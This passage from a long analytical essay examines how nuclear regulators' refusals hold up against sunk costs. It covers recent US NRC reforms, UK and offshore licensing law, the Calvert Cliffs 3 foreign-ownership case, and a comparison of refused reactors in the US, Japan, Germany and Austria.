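One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to decide on reactor licenses within 18 months, carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and reconsider two long-standing principles of radiation protection. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionately to the risk of cancer. The second, ALARA, requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and not merely below a fixed limit. The White House said that the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners, as NBC Los Angeles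 reported in *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, but Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, the following month.

Other orders opened a way for the Departments of Energy and Defense to authorize reactors under their own powers, with no direct role for the NRC. Trump directed the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors that would reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026.

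Four reactors did so. Power Magazine's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) dates the first to June 4 and the last to 12:20 a.m. on July 4. Aalo, which built the last one, had broken ground only eight months earlier. The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated having "surpassed that ask". A safety regulator does not normally have a target for the number of plants it approves by a set date, and officials with such a target have a reason to avoid refusing. The hazard was small, however. At least two of the reactors, including Aalo's, ran at zero power, meaning they produced almost no heat and so built up little radioactive waste.

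None of the four can sell electricity commercially without a license from the NRC, but the two routes are now connected. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs*, advertised the combination to developers as a "triple win" of federal land, a first reactor under "agile" Energy Department oversight, and then a faster NRC review. In the autumn of 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse data from the Energy and Defense Departments' reactors. Applicants must still meet all NRC requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

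The NRC insists that it will still review every application independently. FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the agency the rule could bypass civilian oversight. A working test reactor is better evidence than a drawing, and Brennan would have approved of learning from it. But by the time the NRC first rules on a design, the company has already built a reactor and the Energy Department has called it a success.

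By late November 2026 the NRC was well advanced in rewriting its own rules but had not finished. In March it approved a new optional licensing system for advanced reactors, which, as Campbell noted in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), does not use the term ALARA. In July it proposed removing ALARA from its radiation rules altogether and, on the same day, published a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing. It published another package on September 24, with comments due by November 9, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he hoped to have the final licensing rule before the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027.

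Some of the changes affect the checks that Brennan relied on in 1961. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still reviews what the NRC thinks the law requires, but under a rule published on November 17 it would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and lose its routine role in license renewals. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Opponents of a license can still demand a hearing, but the judges now have strict deadlines for finishing it. The NRC dropped two of its proposed restrictions, including limits on representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

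### Delay, safety and the demand for power

The reformers argue that the old rules caused delay without adding safety. Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of Constellation, which runs more American reactors than any other company, complained at the signing ceremony about "answering silly questions, not the important ones". NRC officials argue that ALARA led to excessive caution and open-ended demands at very low doses, and that clear numerical limits can protect people at less cost. Vogtle supports their argument, because some changes there needed approval even though they may have had no bearing on safety.

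Faster decisions could reduce the problem that Douglas described. A company that expects an answer within 18 months has less reason to start building while it waits, and the NRC can still refuse by the deadline. But slow regulation cannot explain all of the industry's difficulties. NBC Los Angeles attributes the closure of a dozen reactors in recent years to competition from cheap natural gas. Constellation closed its Three Mile Island reactor for economic reasons and now wants to restart it.

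A deadline is also harder to meet with fewer people. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that favors nuclear power, supports many of the changes in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* but asks for guardrails. It also wants the NRC to publish its commissioners' votes and what its staff send them, which would make it easier to see who decided what.

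Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf think the pressure comes largely from the AI industry. In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies that industry's social effects, they note that AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. They argue that this gap is driving efforts to weaken ALARA and the no-threshold model without well-tested replacements, and to reduce regulators' independence in the name of an AI race. They also see a conflict of interest in AI companies investing in the nuclear firms whose power they plan to buy.

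They also object to using language models to draft licensing documents. They think the purpose of writing these documents is for engineers to work out why the plant is safe, and that generating the text faster does not help them do it. Wilkinson had made much the same point about safety cases.

Good evidence supports part of Guerra and Khlaaf's argument. A White House official said the new federal route would allow reactors to power AI data centers, and Aalo intends to sell its commercial reactors to them. But the administration also wants more electricity for the public grid, and companies like Constellation had their own reasons to want quicker permits. Guerra and Khlaaf show that a powerful group of customers is pressing for faster approval and that the rules are loosening, but not that the NRC has licensed a plant it would once have refused.

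### What this view predicts

If money already spent constrains regulators, we would expect refusals to be common before construction and rare after it. Regulators who found a fault in a finished plant would prefer delays, conditions and repairs to refusal. When one did refuse, as a licensing board did in 1984 with the nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois, appeals bodies, courts or politicians would quickly look for a way to let the plant run.

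A low number of late refusals would be weak evidence on its own. Early reviews weed out some of the worst projects, so even a fearless regulator would have fewer reasons to refuse the plants that remain. The bargaining view also predicts few late refusals, because an owner with a finished plant will pay for almost any repair. The way to tell that view from Humphrey and Douglas's is to look at finished plants with serious faults and see who gave way. If owners usually paid to correct the fault, their sunk money strengthened the regulator. If regulators or the authorities above them usually accepted the plant with the fault uncorrected, Humphrey and Douglas were right.

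## The case that the license, not the site, does the work

A regulator can also refuse a company that has not built anything. The bargaining view requires a finished plant that traps its owner, and Humphrey and Douglas feared that a finished plant would tempt officials to give way, but in this case there is no plant. The refusal can still hold because the law forbids anyone to build or run a reactor or an oil platform without permission. A company that went ahead anyway would be committing a crime, and so would the people whose help it needed. On this view, people who live near the hazard supply the political support, because they gain most from a refusal and have the strongest reason to punish a government that overrides it.

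### What the law forbids

The UK's Nuclear Installations Act begins with a ban on installing or operating a reactor without a site license. In England, Wales and Scotland, anyone who breaks the ban can go to prison for up to two years. The prosecutor has to show only that the plant had no license, not that it was dangerous.

The ban on operating without a license also determines who loses by delay. A plant that needs permission stands idle at its owner's expense until it is granted, whereas a company whose activity is lawful until someone stops it can carry on while officials gather evidence and lawyers argue. An official with doubts can withhold consent, and a minister who wants the plant to run must find someone willing to sign the permission and answer for it. Neither Britain nor the United States requires an operating license for AI models, so in both countries the government must act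 to stop one from running.

American law also requires the NRC to make a finding before a reactor runs. Under the two-step procedure, it must find reasonable assurance of safety; under a combined license, it must find that the finished plant matches the license. The owners of the first new reactor at Vogtle could not load fuel until the NRC made that finding in August 2022. A court that thinks the NRC refused for a bad reason will normally send the question back to the agency rather than make the safety finding itself, so an owner who wins in court may still not be allowed to operate.

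### One company and its staff

Under the British Act, only a company or similar corporate body can hold a site license, and the license cannot be transferred. An owner that ONR has refused therefore cannot keep operating by passing the plant to a friendlier company. The new operator needs its own license, as at Hunterston B, and ONR revokes the old one when the new one takes effect. ONR expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff at first, and it may want to see the two organizations work side by side before it decides. License holders must also report any change of 5% or more in their ownership, and ONR passes the information to the government.

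ONR must attach to a license whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it can add or change them at any time. Under UK law, if someone breaches a condition, both that person and the company are guilty of an offense. A shift manager whose employer tells him to ignore a hold point therefore has a personal reason to refuse.

The United States goes further and licenses each control-room operator. Operators must pass an NRC-approved written examination and an operating test, and each license covers a particular plant and lasts six years. A reactor may not run without enough licensed operators on shift. Its owner also needs fuel, and an American supplier may deliver enriched uranium only to someone licensed to receive it.

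An owner who wanted to defy a refusal would therefore have to persuade operators to risk their careers and a fuel company to risk its own license. In the bargaining account, the regulator has to make obedience worth more to the owner than leaving. Licensing law also gives the regulator a hold over everyone whose work the owner needs. The owners described so far all obeyed, so it is hard to say how strong that hold would be against a determined owner.

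The operator must also pay for accidents. In Britain, liability is strict, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The licensee is liable even if an exceptional, unforeseeable natural disaster caused the accident, but not if an act of war did. Injured people have up to 30 years to claim. Parliament capped the total for each accident at the equivalent of €70 million for one category of sites and €160 million for another, and the operator must have government-approved insurance or other funds. In the United States, each operator of a large reactor must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any such reactor.

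Losing the license does not end these duties. ONR can still direct the former operator to prevent radiation from harming anyone, and the company remains liable until the regulator gives notice that the danger has passed or another company takes a license for the site. ONR notes that a company that has held a license remains a licensee "in perpetuity" for the purposes of the Act. An owner who gives up after a refusal therefore still bears the cost of what is left behind. This cost is one source of the negative outside value in the bargaining formula. The law creates it, although the radioactive material does have to stay somewhere.

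However, the British license is more closely tied to the site than this view implies. It applies to a defined piece of land or sea, and the Act excludes reactors that are part of a means of transport, so a reactor that propels a ship needs other rules.

### Permission at sea

Britain's ban on operating offshore without an accepted safety case is now set out in the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. The regulations implemented a European directive adopted after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator now decide jointly whether to accept a case. The ban covers mobile drilling rigs as well as fixed platforms, so a rig that has been drilling lawfully off Norway still needs an accepted British safety case before it can drill off Scotland.

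Britain's right to insist on this comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 60 gives a coastal state exclusive jurisdiction, including on safety, over installations used to exploit resources in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. Article 80 applies the same rule to installations on the continental shelf, the seabed whose resources the state has rights over. A foreign-flagged rig also has obligations to its flag state, but it still needs the coastal state's permission to drill.

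Because the jurisdiction is exclusive, no other government can lawfully permit drilling in the same field. After a refusal, the rig's owner can look for work elsewhere, but the oil company that hired the rig cannot move the field. Any replacement rig will need a safety case that the same regulator has accepted. The law therefore controls access to the oil even if the rig leaves. This works only because the oil cannot be moved, so the license view still depends partly on geography, with an immobile resource in place of an immobile plant.

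### Calvert Cliffs 3

A proposed reactor in Maryland provides a better test, because its owner had not built it. In 2007 two subsidiaries of UniStar applied for a combined license to add a third reactor to the Calvert Cliffs power station. UniStar then belonged in nearly equal shares to Constellation, an American company, and EDF, which was about 85% owned by the French government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred the NRC from licensing a reactor to any company that it knew or had reason to believe was "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners.

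Four groups that opposed the reactor raised this objection in November 2008. It was unclear whether a 50% foreign share was allowed, because neither the Act nor the NRC's rules set a maximum. In late 2010 EDF bought Constellation's half. According to World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence*, the cost of securing federal loan guarantees had made the project commercially unviable for Constellation.

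UniStar offered a plan to keep EDF's influence out of sensitive matters. A committee of American citizens on its board would have the exclusive right to decide anything the law required to be under American control. The NRC's staff rejected the plan in April 2011 but said they would keep reviewing the rest of the application while UniStar considered its options. UniStar said it was looking for an American partner and argued that the hearing could stay open for up to 17 years.

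In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012), three of the NRC's administrative judges declined to wait. They reasoned that Congress had banned foreign ownership as well as foreign control, joining the words with "or". If a company that was 100% foreign-owned could qualify by giving up control, the word "owned" would have no effect, so a committee of American citizens could not solve the problem. UniStar had cited two cases in which the NRC let wholly foreign-owned companies hold shares in reactors, but those shares were only 9.9% and 2.5%.

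The judges gave UniStar 60 days to find a partner. It did not, and they closed the case on November 1, 2012. In March 2013 the NRC's five commissioners declined to review the decision.

The commissioners' decision was less firm than a press release on Common Dreams (2013) made it sound by calling it the first time they had upheld the denial of a license for a commercial reactor. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, they thought a ruling would be academic because UniStar had already said it did not intend to proceed without an American partner, so they did not decide whether the judges had read the Act correctly. They refused the groups' request to dismiss the application altogether. Instead, they let the staff's review continue, left UniStar free to return with a new owner, and told the staff to reconsider the NRC's policy on foreign ownership.

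No partner appeared, UniStar withdrew the application in 2015, and nobody has built the reactor. The company had spent money preparing its case, but it had no half-built plant to protect and could have walked away at any time. The refusal held anyway, so a regulator can make one stick even when the company is free to leave.

EDF's experience in Britain supports the same conclusion. In November 2012, the month the American judges closed the case, ONR licensed an EDF-controlled company to build two reactors of essentially the same French design at Hinkley Point in Somerset. British law requires the license holder to be a corporation and to report changes in ownership, but it does not bar foreign owners. EDF received opposite answers in the two countries because their licensing laws differed.

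### No other way to reach the customers

Calvert Cliffs 3 does not show that location was irrelevant, however. A reactor that supplies Maryland has to connect to the regional grid, and EDF could not send power there from France. The same ban applied at every other American site in that market, so EDF could not realistically have avoided it by moving the reactor and still served those customers. An oil company is in the same position because it cannot move its field to another country.

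A company that can ship its product can more easily move to another site after a refusal. Before Calvert Cliffs, the only commercial nuclear facility to which the NRC had denied a license was a uranium enrichment plant at Homer, Louisiana, according to Common Dreams. NRC judges denied it in 1997 on the ground of environmental justice, the principle that poor and minority communities should not bear an unfair share of environmental harm. The commissioners reversed part of the decision in 1998, and the company dropped the project. It later obtained an NRC license for a plant in New Mexico, which started enriching uranium in 2010. Utilities could buy enriched uranium from New Mexico as easily as from Louisiana, so the refusal kept the plant out of Homer without stopping the business. The company needed an NRC license to enrich uranium anywhere in the United States, but a plant abroad could have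 sold to American utilities without one.

The refusal in Maryland also blocked little, because the project was already in trouble. UniStar told the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board that power markets had deteriorated significantly. It thought this had hurt the prospects of nuclear projects particularly in PJM, the regional market that includes Maryland, where a new reactor would have depended on market prices for its revenue. If the reactor had promised large profits, an American company might well have bought a share, which would have removed the legal obstacle.

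*New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026), by lawyers at K&L Gates, attributes the cancellation to the ownership rule, because the departure of Constellation, the American partner, left EDF as the only applicant. The rule did stop EDF from going ahead alone, but the loan guarantees and the weak market probably explain why Constellation left and why nobody replaced it. The case cannot show whether the license would have held against an owner with a profitable project and political allies.

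The ground for refusal was also unusual. Nobody disputed that EDF owned all of UniStar, so the judges could decide the question without a technical hearing. A refusal over cracked graphite or a doubtful cooling system rests on contested evidence, and the owner can always offer another study. An inspector defending that kind of refusal gets less help from the wording of a statute than these judges did.

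Congress has since lifted the rule for owners from friendly countries through the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the NRC carried out in *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026). Since July 7, 2026, owners from 37 countries have been able to qualify. They are India and every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, except Turkey, whose defense procurement agency was under American sanctions when the Act became law. A French company can now own an American reactor outright if the NRC finds that the license would not be "inimical", or harmful, to national security or to public health and safety.

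The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the change but notes that the NRC has never published a method for making that judgment. Four opposition groups could enforce the earlier, fixed prohibition in a hearing, but the matter is now left to the agency's discretion. The refusal at Calvert Cliffs lasted as long as the project did, but a legislature can take away this kind of power even though the reactors stay where they are.

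### The people next door

Whether a legislature or a minister overrides a refusal depends partly on who would object. A nuclear accident would do most of its harm near the plant, while the electricity serves a much wider area. Residents therefore have more reason than the average voter to attend a hearing, go to court or change their vote over a reactor. Oil platforms have no residents nearby, so this role falls to the workers and their families, who had a strong claim on public attention after Piper Alpha.

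Under the US Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a licensing decision may affect can request a hearing, and NRC judges have generally presumed that this includes people who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor. At Calvert Cliffs, three of the four groups were national and one was from southern Maryland, and they argued their case without lawyers. They had to file disclosures every month, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board cited this burden as one reason not to leave the case open indefinitely.

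The hearing changed the formal outcome. The NRC's staff already agreed that UniStar was ineligible but were prepared to keep reviewing the application, and the groups turned that open-ended review into a denial. They won on foreign ownership, not local harm, and a French-owned reactor in an empty desert would have broken the same rule. Living near a plant can get people into the hearing, but they still need a legal ground to win.

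Local governments have something more direct to withhold in their cooperation with emergency planning. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC decided not to license new reactors for full power without reasonable assurance that the authorities could and would protect people in an emergency. Planners had to prepare for a radioactive plume within about 10 miles of a large reactor. Evacuating that area takes local police, roads and school buses, and a county can refuse to provide them, as Suffolk County, New York, did for the Shoreham reactor.

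The NRC has since reduced this power. In 1987 it changed its rules to let it accept a utility's own plan if local governments refused to take part. A 2023 rule lets developers of small reactors propose a smaller planning zone, which may end at the plant's boundary. If it does, the developer no longer needs a county evacuation plan to get its license, and the county loses its main way to obstruct the plant.

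In Japan, local consent affects whether reactors restart, though no statute requires it. Operators have signed safety agreements with the prefectures and towns that host reactors, and since the Fukushima accident the national government and the utilities have sought the local governor's agreement before a restart. In December 2017, the Nuclear Regulation Authority cleared two reactors at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. The governor of Niigata prefecture did not agree to a restart until November 2025, and the first of the two reactors started up in January 2026. The regulator caused part of the delay, because it barred TEPCO from moving fuel there between 2021 and 2023 over security failures.

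Niigata's long hesitation shows that local politics can keep a finished plant idle without a license dispute or a court order. But the regulator had approved the plant and the prefecture was using a power of its own, so the case is weak evidence that neighbors strengthen a regulator who refuses. It also counts against Humphrey's fear that a finished plant will always end up running, at least where people nearby remember a recent accident.

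Neighbors sometimes want a plant to reopen. At Sendai, in the south of Japan, the regulator cleared two reactors in September 2014, and by early November the host city and the governor of Kagoshima prefecture had both agreed to a restart. Japanese host towns receive government subsidies on top of the usual jobs and taxes. If the regulator had refused Sendai, those local politicians would probably have pressed it to reverse the decision.

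## Nuclear plants that were refused, and which refusals held

When a finished plant turns out to have a serious fault, the bargaining view predicts that the owner will agree to correct it, whereas Humphrey and Douglas expected the authorities to give way and accept it.

The seven plants below were all finished or nearly finished when someone refused to let them run. A safety regulator refused three. A court, a county and its state, another state government, and a country's voters each stopped one of the other four. The last column gives each refusal's result on the three-part test of whether it sticks.

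| Plant | Money already spent | Who refused, when and why | What the owner did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron, Illinois | Over $3 billion expected for two reactors, the first nearly finished | A licensing board of the NRC, January 1984: doubts about the inspectors who had checked the construction | Brought the results of a reinspection to a new hearing | Held for nine months, until the board accepted the evidence |
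| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan | Seven finished reactors, plus safety upgrades costing on the order of ¥1 trillion | Safety regulator, April 2021: security failures | Corrected them | Held until the regulator lifted the ban in December 2023 |
| Tsuruga 2, Japan | Finished, and in service from 1987 to 2011 | Safety regulator, November 2024: a possible active fault under the reactor | Began a new survey in order to reapply | Holding: idle, not moved, not overridden |
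| Mülheim-Kärlich, West Germany | About 7 billion marks; already running | Federal Administrative Court, September 1988: unlawful building permit | Sought a new permit, then traded its claims for extra output at other reactors | Held, though part of the plant's value moved |
| Shoreham, New York | About $5.5 billion; finished | County and state governments, from 1983: no workable evacuation | Fought, then sold the plant to the state for $1 | Held, although the NRC granted a license |
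| Kalkar, West Germany | About 7 billion marks; finished but never fueled | State government, from the mid-1980s: doubts about breeder reactors | Waited, with federal support | Held: the federal government gave up in 1991 |
| Zwentendorf, Austria | More than 5 billion schillings; finished | Voters, November 1978 | Kept the plant ready until 1985 | Held |

### Faults the owner could correct

Commonwealth Edison had nearly finished the first of two reactors at Byron, 17 miles from Rockford, when a licensing board denied it an operating license on January 13, 1984. Fitzgerald (1985) sent the NRC's commissioners the later appeal ruling, which recounts the dispute, in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*.

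American rules let a company leave quality checks to its construction contractors, provided it makes sure they do them properly. In early 1982 a team of NRC inspectors examined Byron and found no serious construction defects, but it did find weaknesses in how the contractors had tested and certified their own inspectors. An incompetent inspector might have approved bad work, and the team could not recheck the whole plant to find out.

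The company responded with a reinspection program, in which properly certified people rechecked the work that a sample of the inspectors whose certification was in doubt had approved in their first 90 days. An inspector passed if the second check agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on matters such as dimensions and at least 90% of his judgments about the appearance of welds. If he failed, the company checked his next 90 days. If he failed again, it checked the rest of his work and enlarged the sample of inspectors by half.

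The licensing board ruled before the final results were ready. It refused the license because it was still uncertain about the inspectors at an electrical contractor and a piping contractor, whose work Commonwealth Edison was not rechecking in full. It did not think the company was incapable of running a reliable quality program.

In May the NRC's appeal board agreed that nobody should have authorized a license while those doubts remained. But it said the licensing board should have waited for the results, which had come in February, and it sent the case back for another hearing. In those results, every sampled inspector had passed on the measurable work, but five had failed on welds. Four of the five had done no later inspections, so the company tested other inspectors in their place, and they passed. The fifth failed a second time, so the company rechecked all of his work that it could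 still reach, along with work by every colleague who had inspected accessible welds.

Engineers at Sargent & Lundy then evaluated the defects the program had found and judged that none affected safety. The company repaired some and left others as they were. The licensing board accepted the evidence on October 16, 1984, and the first reactor received a low-power license two weeks later. It received its full license on February 14, 1985. The NRC's *Facility Operating License* (1985) still listed unfinished work with deadlines. For example, until the company installed heat sensors in certain charcoal filters, someone had to check the filters for fire every hour.

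Two local groups that opposed the license thought the board had given in. In *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*, their lawyers, Cassel and Wright (1984), objected that the program had sampled inspections without regard to their importance for safety. A sample containing only paperwork, they pointed out, could not have revealed a dangerous fault. The board had also refused to hear one of the groups' experts, an engineer with 25 years' experience in reliability, and had excluded part of the evidence of two others. The groups wanted an evaluation independent of Sargent & Lundy, which had designed the plant.

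Cassel and Wright were advocates, but their criticism of the sample had merit. Checking an inspector's first 90 days of work shows whether he was careful, but gives only indirect evidence of whether bad welds remain in the plant. The licensing board itself said that the program tested inspectors and did not directly inspect the work. The appeal board still upheld the license in December 1984.

Commonwealth Edison began reinspecting its work before the board ruled, so the denial did not prompt the recheck. But the results came a month after the ruling, and the denial forced the company to defend them for several weeks against opponents with their own witnesses and to show what it had done about each defect. By the test used here, the refusal served its purpose, because the board was satisfied before the plant ran. An outsider who doubts the board's judgment will find this less convincing.

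Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority had already cleared two of TEPCO's reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa when it learned of serious security lapses there. A worker had entered the control room on a colleague's identity card, and equipment meant to detect intruders had been out of order. In April 2021 the Authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so it could not load any into a reactor. The Authority lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, once it was satisfied with TEPCO's corrections.

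In both cases the owner provided what the authorities wanted, as the bargaining view predicts. But an owner with a movable plant might have done the same, because the corrections were cheap compared with the value of a working reactor.

### Faults in the ground

The owner of the Tsuruga plant, on Japan's west coast, can't fix the problem with its second reactor. Rules the Authority introduced in 2013 prohibit reactor buildings above an active fault, a crack in the rock that could move again. Panels of experts concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that such a fault lay under the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*. The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied in November 2015 to restart the reactor.

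The review took nearly nine years. The Authority partly blamed the company, whose papers contained many mistakes and falsified data, as Argus Media's *Japan’s NRA rejects restart for Tsuruga No.2 reactor* reported. In 2024 the review team examined whether a fault found in a trench on the site could still move and whether it continued under the reactor. The team concluded that the possibility of an active fault directly beneath the building "cannot be denied". The Authority made the refusal official that November, the first time it had refused a restart.

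The company had to show that the fault was not active. The evidence remained mixed, so the reactor stayed off, although the Authority did not claim to have proved that the fault was active. Douglas had expected officials to lean towards letting a finished plant run, but in this case they did not.

The owner stands to lose the reactor's future income, V in the earlier formula, and the original cost has little to do with its decision to persist. Fukui Prefecture (2026) records that the reactor entered commercial service in February 1987 and has produced about 192 billion kilowatt-hours, so the company had probably recovered much of its money before 2011. It can also wait longer than most owners, because the regional utilities that buy its power have kept paying it fixed charges while its reactors generate nothing.

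Japan Atomic Power Company began a new geological survey for Tsuruga 2 on 16 September 2025. It plans to finish the first round in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027 and then reapply, according to Japan Energy Hub's *JAPC aims to complete first round of additional Tsuruga 2 surveys* (2025). The company's status notice of 3 August 2026, *敦賀発電所の近況について* (2026), shows the survey still in progress and the reactor still idle. If a second review took as long as the first, the reactor would be about 50 years old at the time of the decision. The Japan Times described a restart as "virtually impossible", though the rules allow a new application.

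In August 2026 the Japanese government's earthquake panel placed a fault that crosses the Tsuruga site in its highest risk class, meaning a chance of at least 3% that it will cause an earthquake in the next 30 years, according to UDN's *日本評估：近畿發生規模6.8以上地震機率過半*. This may not be the disputed fault under the reactor, but the rating makes it harder for the owner to prove that the ground is safe.

No minister or court has overridden the refusal in two years of government policy favouring more nuclear power. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) notes that the energy plan of February 2025 dropped a phrase about reducing dependence on nuclear power and called for the fullest use of existing plants. The refusal may be harder to uphold if the company reapplies with better evidence.

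Geology also led to the closure of Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine, though by court order. The builders moved the reactor some 70 meters from its planned position because of a fault in the ground. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate let construction go ahead without properly reassessing the new position. Neighbors sued, and in September 1988, two years after the reactor first supplied electricity, the Federal Administrative Court ruled the original 1975 permit unlawful. The utility RWE had to shut the plant down.

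The state wanted the finished plant to run, as Humphrey feared a government would, and spent ten years trying to make it lawful. It issued a new permit in 1990, but the courts annulled that one too, and the last appeal failed in 1998.

RWE did recover something from the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich. In the 2000 agreement to phase out nuclear power, it gave up its license application and its claim for damages against the state in exchange for the right to generate an additional 107 billion kilowatt-hours at other reactors. RWE could not move the reactor, but this allowance gave the plant a value elsewhere that its concrete and steel did not have. Part of Germany's 2021 compensation paid RWE for output rights it could no longer use. The refusal still held, because the hazard at Mülheim-Kärlich ended and the other reactors had their own licenses.

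Courts do not always stop a reactor that they find unlawful. In December 2020 a district court in Osaka canceled the permit for two reactors at Ohi, finding that the Nuclear Regulation Authority had not properly examined how strong an earthquake might be. The ruling did not take effect while the state appealed, and the reactors ran in the meantime. The Osaka High Court reversed it on 28 May 2026, as Jiji Press reported in *規制委の設置許可は妥当＝「不合理認められず」* (2026). In Germany, it took a ruling for the neighbors from the highest administrative court to shut the Mülheim-Kärlich plant.

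### Refusals by governments and voters

At Shoreham, on Long Island, the safety regulator sided with the plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO). LILCO had almost finished the reactor when Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate the surrounding area in an accident and would take no part in emergency planning. The island is long and narrow, and people east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to escape. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

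The NRC relaxed its emergency planning rules in 1987, and in April 1989 it gave LILCO a license to run the reactor at full power. But LILCO had agreed that February to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar and never operate it commercially. In return the state let it raise its electricity prices, so its customers paid for much of a plant they never used.

The state offered LILCO a payment for giving up, which is D in the earlier formula. The federal regulator could override the county's objection to the license, but it could not make LILCO use the license. LILCO had been paying interest on billions of dollars for years while the reactor produced no income, and another legal victory would have brought more years of resistance from the state, which set LILCO's prices.

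Kalkar, near the Dutch border, was a breeder reactor like the one on Lake Erie. German states issue nuclear permits on behalf of the federal government, so North Rhine-Westphalia's licensing authority was also an elected government with its own energy policy. It had approved construction in stages, but when the plant was finished in the mid-1980s, the state's Social Democratic government withheld the last permit the owners needed to load fuel. The government cited the dangers of the breeder design, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 made its position easier to defend.

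The federal government disagreed, and in May 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the federal government had the legal power to instruct the state. It nevertheless abandoned the breeder reactor in March 1991. The project still faced the prospect of more delay, and neither the utilities nor the manufacturer wanted to go on paying to keep an idle plant ready. A Dutch businessman bought the site and turned it into an amusement park.

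Austria finished its only nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and then held a referendum on whether to switch it on. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, when an attempt to lift the ban failed, and later sold some of its parts for use in German reactors of the same type.

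None of the people who refused these three plants wanted a repair. An owner can offer nothing that would satisfy a county that thinks no evacuation can work, or a public that does not want nuclear power. The owners were as trapped as the bargaining view implies, but that gave nobody leverage over safety because there was nothing to bargain about. The billions already spent did not save the plants, which counts against a strong version of Humphrey's fear. That spending may have affected the terms on which the owners gave up, most obviously at Shoreham.

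These refusals also held without support from licensing law. In New York the NRC had granted the license, and in Austria there was no finding that the plant was unsafe. The people who refused could hold out for longer than the owner could afford to wait.

### What a month of waiting costs

TEPCO has estimated that each reactor it restarts at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa adds about ¥100 billion to its yearly profit. At that rate, the ban on moving fuel, which lasted just over 32 months, cost TEPCO up to ¥270 billion if it kept one reactor from running, and up to twice that if it kept two.

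Those figures are upper limits, because the governor of Niigata did not agree to a restart until almost two years after the ban ended. If he would have waited that long anyway, the ban cost TEPCO nothing in lost electricity, but it may have been one of his reasons for waiting. Vanguard's *Japan restarts world's biggest nuclear plant again* (2026) reports that TEPCO started reactor 6 in January, shut it down a day later because of an alarm, and started it again in February.

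TEPCO also had a financial reason to restart reactors 6 and 7 quickly. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) explains that the company had already set its electricity prices as if both were running, so it had to cover the difference itself while they were idle. Even so, its prices were at least 10% higher than those of two western utilities that had restarted more reactors. The electricity would go to customers around Tokyo, but a survey by Niigata prefecture found that about 60% of Niigata residents opposed the restart.

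No fine is likely to match a loss of ¥8 billion a month that continues until the regulator is satisfied. A refusal therefore puts the most pressure on owners whose plants could earn the most. They can reduce the loss by fixing the fault quickly, or try to reduce it by deceiving the regulator.

Chubu Electric Power did the latter at Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, about 200 km west of Tokyo in an area exposed to very large earthquakes. The company had applied to restart reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. It estimated that restarting would cut its power-buying costs by about ¥260 billion a year, according to Kim's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*. An outside panel found that its staff had selected earthquake data to make the results fit the requirements. Business Day's *Chubu Electric president and chair resign over falsified quake‑safety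 data* (2026) reports that senior managers had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the permit team over the slow review. The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn* adds that two internal warnings had led to no proper action.

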